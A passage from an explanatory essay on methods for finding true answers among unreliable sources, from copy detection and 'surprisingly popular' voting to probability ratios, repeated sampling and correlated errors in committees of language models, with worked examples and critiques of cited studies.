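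The formula fails differently when one source copies another. Suppose source 1 is right 90% of the time, source 2 is right 60% of the time, and source 3 copies every answer from source 2. Sources 2 and 3 always agree, and each agrees with source 1 on 58% of questions. The formula then gives a reliability of 100% for sources 2 and 3 but only 58% for source 1, which is the best of the three.

### Detecting copying through shared mistakes

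Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, developed a way to detect copying between web sources. Two accurate sources will agree on many true answers even if neither copied the other. But there are usually many ways to be wrong, and independent sources rarely make the same mistake, so shared mistakes suggest copying.

Let ε be the probability that an independent answer is wrong, *n* the number of possible wrong answers, and *c* the share of a copier's answers that it copies. Then the odds that one of two sources copied from the other change as follows:

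- each true answer they share multiplies the odds by 1 − *c* + *c*/(1 − ε)
- each mistake they share multiplies the odds by 1 − *c* + *cn*/ε
- each disagreement multiplies the odds by 1 − *c*

With ε = 0.2, *n* = 10 and *c* = 0.8, these factors are 1.2, 40.2 and 0.2. Suppose the odds of copying start at 1 to 4, and two sources agree on ten answers and disagree on three. If all ten shared answers are true, the odds are about 81 to 1 against copying. If three of the ten are false, the odds are about 466 to 1 in favour of copying.

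Dong and colleagues then reduce the weight of answers that a source probably copied. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copied from a third that had three errors, so a simple vote gets three employers wrong. Discounting the copies corrects two of these, and giving more weight to accurate sources corrects the third.

The method uses shared mistakes to detect copying, but it also needs to know which sources copied to tell which answers are mistakes. Dong and colleagues therefore start from provisional estimates and alternate between the two steps. This can fail when an error is widespread. If the provisional answer to the Eden question is "an apple", the sources that say Genesis names no fruit appear to share a mistake, and the method would treat them as likely copiers. The basic version also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely,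 so it could misclassify people as copiers when they independently mistake a state's largest city for its capital.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

Prelec and colleagues' solution is to ask people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. They then select the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than respondents predicted. Suppose 65% of people say Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average they predicted that 75% would. The other 35% answered "no", against a predicted 25%, so the method selects "no", which is correct. It also selects the correct answer for both cities in the table.

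The proof compares the actual world with one in which the correct answer is wrong. More people vote for an answer when it is true than would if it were false, because their evidence depends on the facts. People do not know which world they are in, so their predictions of the answer's vote share fall between its shares in the two worlds. On average, they therefore predict too few votes for the correct answer.

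This guarantee assumes a very large number of ideal reasoners who have the same background knowledge and understand how votes depend on the truth. Some departures from this ideal do little harm, such as people simply predicting the vote in whichever world they think more likely. If people have no idea what others think and predict an even split, the method gives the same answer as a majority vote, as the economist Aurelien Baillon noted in *Better wisdom from crowds* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2017). With more than two options, several answers can be more popular than predicted, and the method must also account for how predictions differ between people who gave different answers.

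Other departures can make the method select a wrong answer. If 6% of people believed that the Earth is flat and respondents predicted that only 4% did, the surprisingly popular answer would be that it is flat. And if the available evidence is misleading, even ideal respondents will choose the wrong answer because it fits that evidence.

Across 490 yes-or-no items, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors. But every state capital item asked whether a state's largest city was its capital, so informed people could easily anticipate the popular mistake. On general trivia, the reduction was only 14%. Respondents predicted a nearly even split on 81% of those items, which left the method few chances to overturn the majority.

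The method can help even when everyone has the same bias, as in professionals' judgments of art prices. Since most artworks are cheap, people hesitate to call an unfamiliar one expensive. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but a majority vote of the panel had only a 10% chance. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

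Pretraining text contains few explicit predictions of what others believe, but phrases such as "most people think that Eve ate an apple" provide similar information.

### Surprisingly likely answers from base models

Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, adapted this idea to single base models from the GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 families. Goel's score for an answer *r* to a question *q* is

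P(*r* given *q*)/P(*r* given only "?")

The numerator is the probability that the model writes the answer after the question, and the denominator is the probability that it writes the same words after a bare question mark. Suppose "an apple" has a probability of 0.08 after the Eden question and 0.004 after the question mark, while "no fruit is named" has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.0005. The apple is the more probable answer to the question, but its ratio is 20 and the correct answer's is 40.

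Goel had the models choose among TruthfulQA's reference answers. Taking the answer with the highest ratio instead of the highest probability raised LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy from 34% to 58%. (Goel's text credits this 24-point gain to the 70-billion-parameter model, but the detailed results show a gain of 21 points there.)

Much of the gain may have nothing to do with popularity. A long answer has a low probability both with and without the question, so the ratio also removes the penalty for length. Goel tested a simpler rule that adjusts only for the number of tokens:

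| Model | Most probable answer | Adjusted for length | Highest ratio | Second most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36% | 36% | 52% | 54% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% | 53% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 37% | 51% | 58% | 54% |

Adjusting for length accounted for 20 of the 24 points for LLaMA-2 7B. It made almost no difference to the GPT-2 models, so length cannot explain their gains.

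The last column follows from two other rules that Goel tried, both of which choose between the model's two most probable answers. One picks the answer that is less probable without the question, and the other picks the one that is more probable. For LLaMA-2 7B, they scored 47% and 40%. On every question, one rule picks the most probable answer and the other picks the second. The most probable answer is right 34% of the time, so the second must be right 47 + 40 − 34 = 53% of the time. Always taking the second most probable answer on TruthfulQA would therefore do nearly as well as the ratio for the LLaMA-2 models, and slightly better for GPT-2 XL. TruthfulQA's questions were written so that the obvious answer is wrong, so almost any rule that avoids the obvious answer will score higher.

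But the ratio does more than reverse the model's choices. LLaMA-2 7B's highest-ratio answer was right on 58% of the questions where its most probable answer was wrong, and on 57% of the questions where its most probable answer was right. Goel also tested the ratio on StoryCloze, where the model chooses between two endings to a short story. The ratio raised LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy from 77% to 82%, whereas always choosing the less probable ending would have scored 23%.

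For LLaMA-2 7B, the ratio did better in 28 of TruthfulQA's 38 categories, including an improvement from 33% to 73% on the one called "misconceptions". It made no difference in three and did worse in seven:

| Category | Most probable answer | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 75% | 8% |
| Logical falsehoods | 86% | 29% |
| Politics | 60% | 10% |
| Questions that depend on the current time | 44% | 6% |
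| Statistics | 60% | 40% |
| False memories that many people share | 67% | 50% |
| Language | 76% | 67% |

Goel notes that in many of these categories the correct answer is "I have no comment". That reply could follow almost any question, so the ratio lowers its score. Some categories contain only a few questions, so the smaller drops could be due to chance.

A more basic problem is that an answer's probability after a bare question mark measures how common its words are in general, not what people believe about the question. If the popular misconception were that Eve ate a quince, the ratio could favour the quince because people seldom mention quinces elsewhere. In Prelec and colleagues' studies, by contrast, respondents predicted how others would answer the same question. A closer equivalent would divide by the answer's probability after "Most people think that" and the question's subject,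 and would use true and false answers of equal length. Goel suggests other contexts closer to the question but uses only a question mark for TruthfulQA.

### Polling one model many times

Another approach is to sample many answers from one model and take the most common. This can remove occasional errors, but not errors the model makes most of the time. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on each question in half of a list of yes-or-no questions, and a 30% chance on each question in the other half. Taking the majority vote of 25 samples raises accuracy on the first half and lowers it by the same amount on the second, so overall accuracy stays at 50%.

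In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining repeated answers improves on a single answer. They used five tuned models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters and yes-or-no questions about expert knowledge, general facts, common sense and events after the models' training. They drew 25 answers per question from each model and combined them in five ways, including a majority vote and votes weighted by the model's stated confidence. No method consistently beat a single answer. Pooling all 125 answers from the five models did not consistently help either.

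For the surprisingly popular method, they also asked each model what percentage of language models would say yes. The table compares three methods on expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam and factual questions from BoolQ:

| Model | Expert: single answer | Expert: majority | Expert: surprisingly popular | Factual: single answer | Factual: majority | Factual: surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
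| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 61.1% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1% | 11.7% | 11.2% | 74.0% | 79.9% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7% | 8.7% | 8.4% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2% | 25.1% | 22.8% | 74.8% | 77.0% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4% | 20.2% | 25.4% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 72.1% |

The clearest improvement is GPT-OSS-20B's gain of about 6 points on factual questions, but there were only 100 of these, and the margin of error was about 8 points. The expert set had 35 questions, and the results do not support the claim in an appendix that surprisingly popular voting brought large gains on them.

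Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time on the expert questions. They took this to suggest that the method's signal pointed away from the truth there. But on yes-or-no questions, reversing any rule that is usually wrong produces a high score. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models had failed, which may explain why all the rules scored so far below 50%.

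The models predicted one another's answers much better than they judged whether their own were correct. The surprisingly popular method needs a minority who know the truth and expect to be outvoted, but the researchers rarely found one among the models. No method did better than chance on the forecasting questions, but these are a weaker test because the models may have had no useful information about those events.

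In mathematics, the most common answer is often right. On problems from the MATH benchmark, the most frequent of 200 answers was right for 74% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of repeated sampling in mathematics to programs that check the answers, but these figures suggest that agreement alone is also informative. However, when the most frequent answer was wrong, it made up 65% to 87% of all the wrong answers.

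### Polling different models

Different models could correct one another if they made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option in multiple-choice tests. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they chose wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

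The models could have produced these figures without learning the errors from one another or from the same pages. If three wrong options attracted 70%, 20% and 10% of independent mistakes, two models that were both wrong would choose the same option 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time, because one option was more tempting. Mistakes in the answer key could also cause accurate models to be marked wrong on the same questions. Shared errors do as much harm to a vote when they come from a tempting option as when they come from copying. The leaderboards include tuned models, so some of the shared errors may not come from pretraining.

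Agreement among models varies widely from question to question, even when every model is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions that every model in a group of 37 got wrong. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what random choice would give, to 100%.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, including 20 tuned open models. The models judged factual claims, mathematical solutions, code and answers to TruthfulQA. Li and Hai assumed that a model approves an item when a hidden score passes a cutoff, and estimated how strongly these scores were correlated between models.

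For repeated samples from the same model, the median correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples made almost no difference. For open models from different families, it averaged about 0.6. In Li and Hai's simplest model, an infinitely large committee has an error rate of

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ)

where *p* is each member's accuracy, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *p* is 0.8 and ρ is 0.6, the committee is wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single member. Different models therefore do help one another, but the improvement stops well short of certainty.

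Changing the number of votes needed to approve a claim can also help. A committee should require more than a simple majority if accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one, and less than a majority if the reverse is true. Choosing the threshold this way reduced the average error, weighted by seriousness, by 15.7% compared with a majority vote. About four-fifths of this improvement came from weighting the two kinds of error differently, and the rest from allowing for errors the models shared. The method needs labelled examples to estimate the models' error patterns. Li and Hai used half of the items for this and tested the thresholds on the other half.

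A majority vote can also be more accurate than most of the models voting but less accurate than the best one. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including tuned ones. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When several models missed a question, on average 87% of those models chose the same wrong option.

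The vote was almost 10 points more accurate than the 15 models' average of 74.6% and beat 11 of them. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, but someone who doesn't know which model is best could reasonably prefer the vote. They also infer that the group collectively "knows" the answers because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But each question had four options, so at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

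An answer key would let us weight each model's vote by its accuracy. Ai and colleagues' formula would give Gemini's vote about 2.4 times the weight of the vote from Command R, the weakest model, which scored 57.7%. But the formula assumes that models make errors independently, so it would give too much combined weight to models that share an error.

Ai and colleagues also developed methods that estimate reliability from how often models agree, without an answer key. They report that these beat majority voting on several benchmarks. In their theoretical setting, surprisingly popular voting did no better than a majority vote. One reason is that they derived the predictions from the models' general rates of agreement instead of asking about each question. Suppose that every pair of models agrees at the same rate *g* on yes-or-no questions, and that a share *v* of them gives a certain answer.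 The predicted share is then *vg* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *g*), and the actual share exceeds it by

(1 − *g*)(2*v* − 1)

This is positive only if *v* is more than one half, so the surprisingly popular answer is always the majority's. The predictions contain no information about which questions attract popular mistakes.

These polls do not show how well base models would correct one another. Models trained on largely the same web pages are like jurors who have all seen the same evidence, so adding more models cannot correct an error in that evidence. A better test would poll base models trained on separate collections of text and compare them with an equal number trained on a single collection of the same size.
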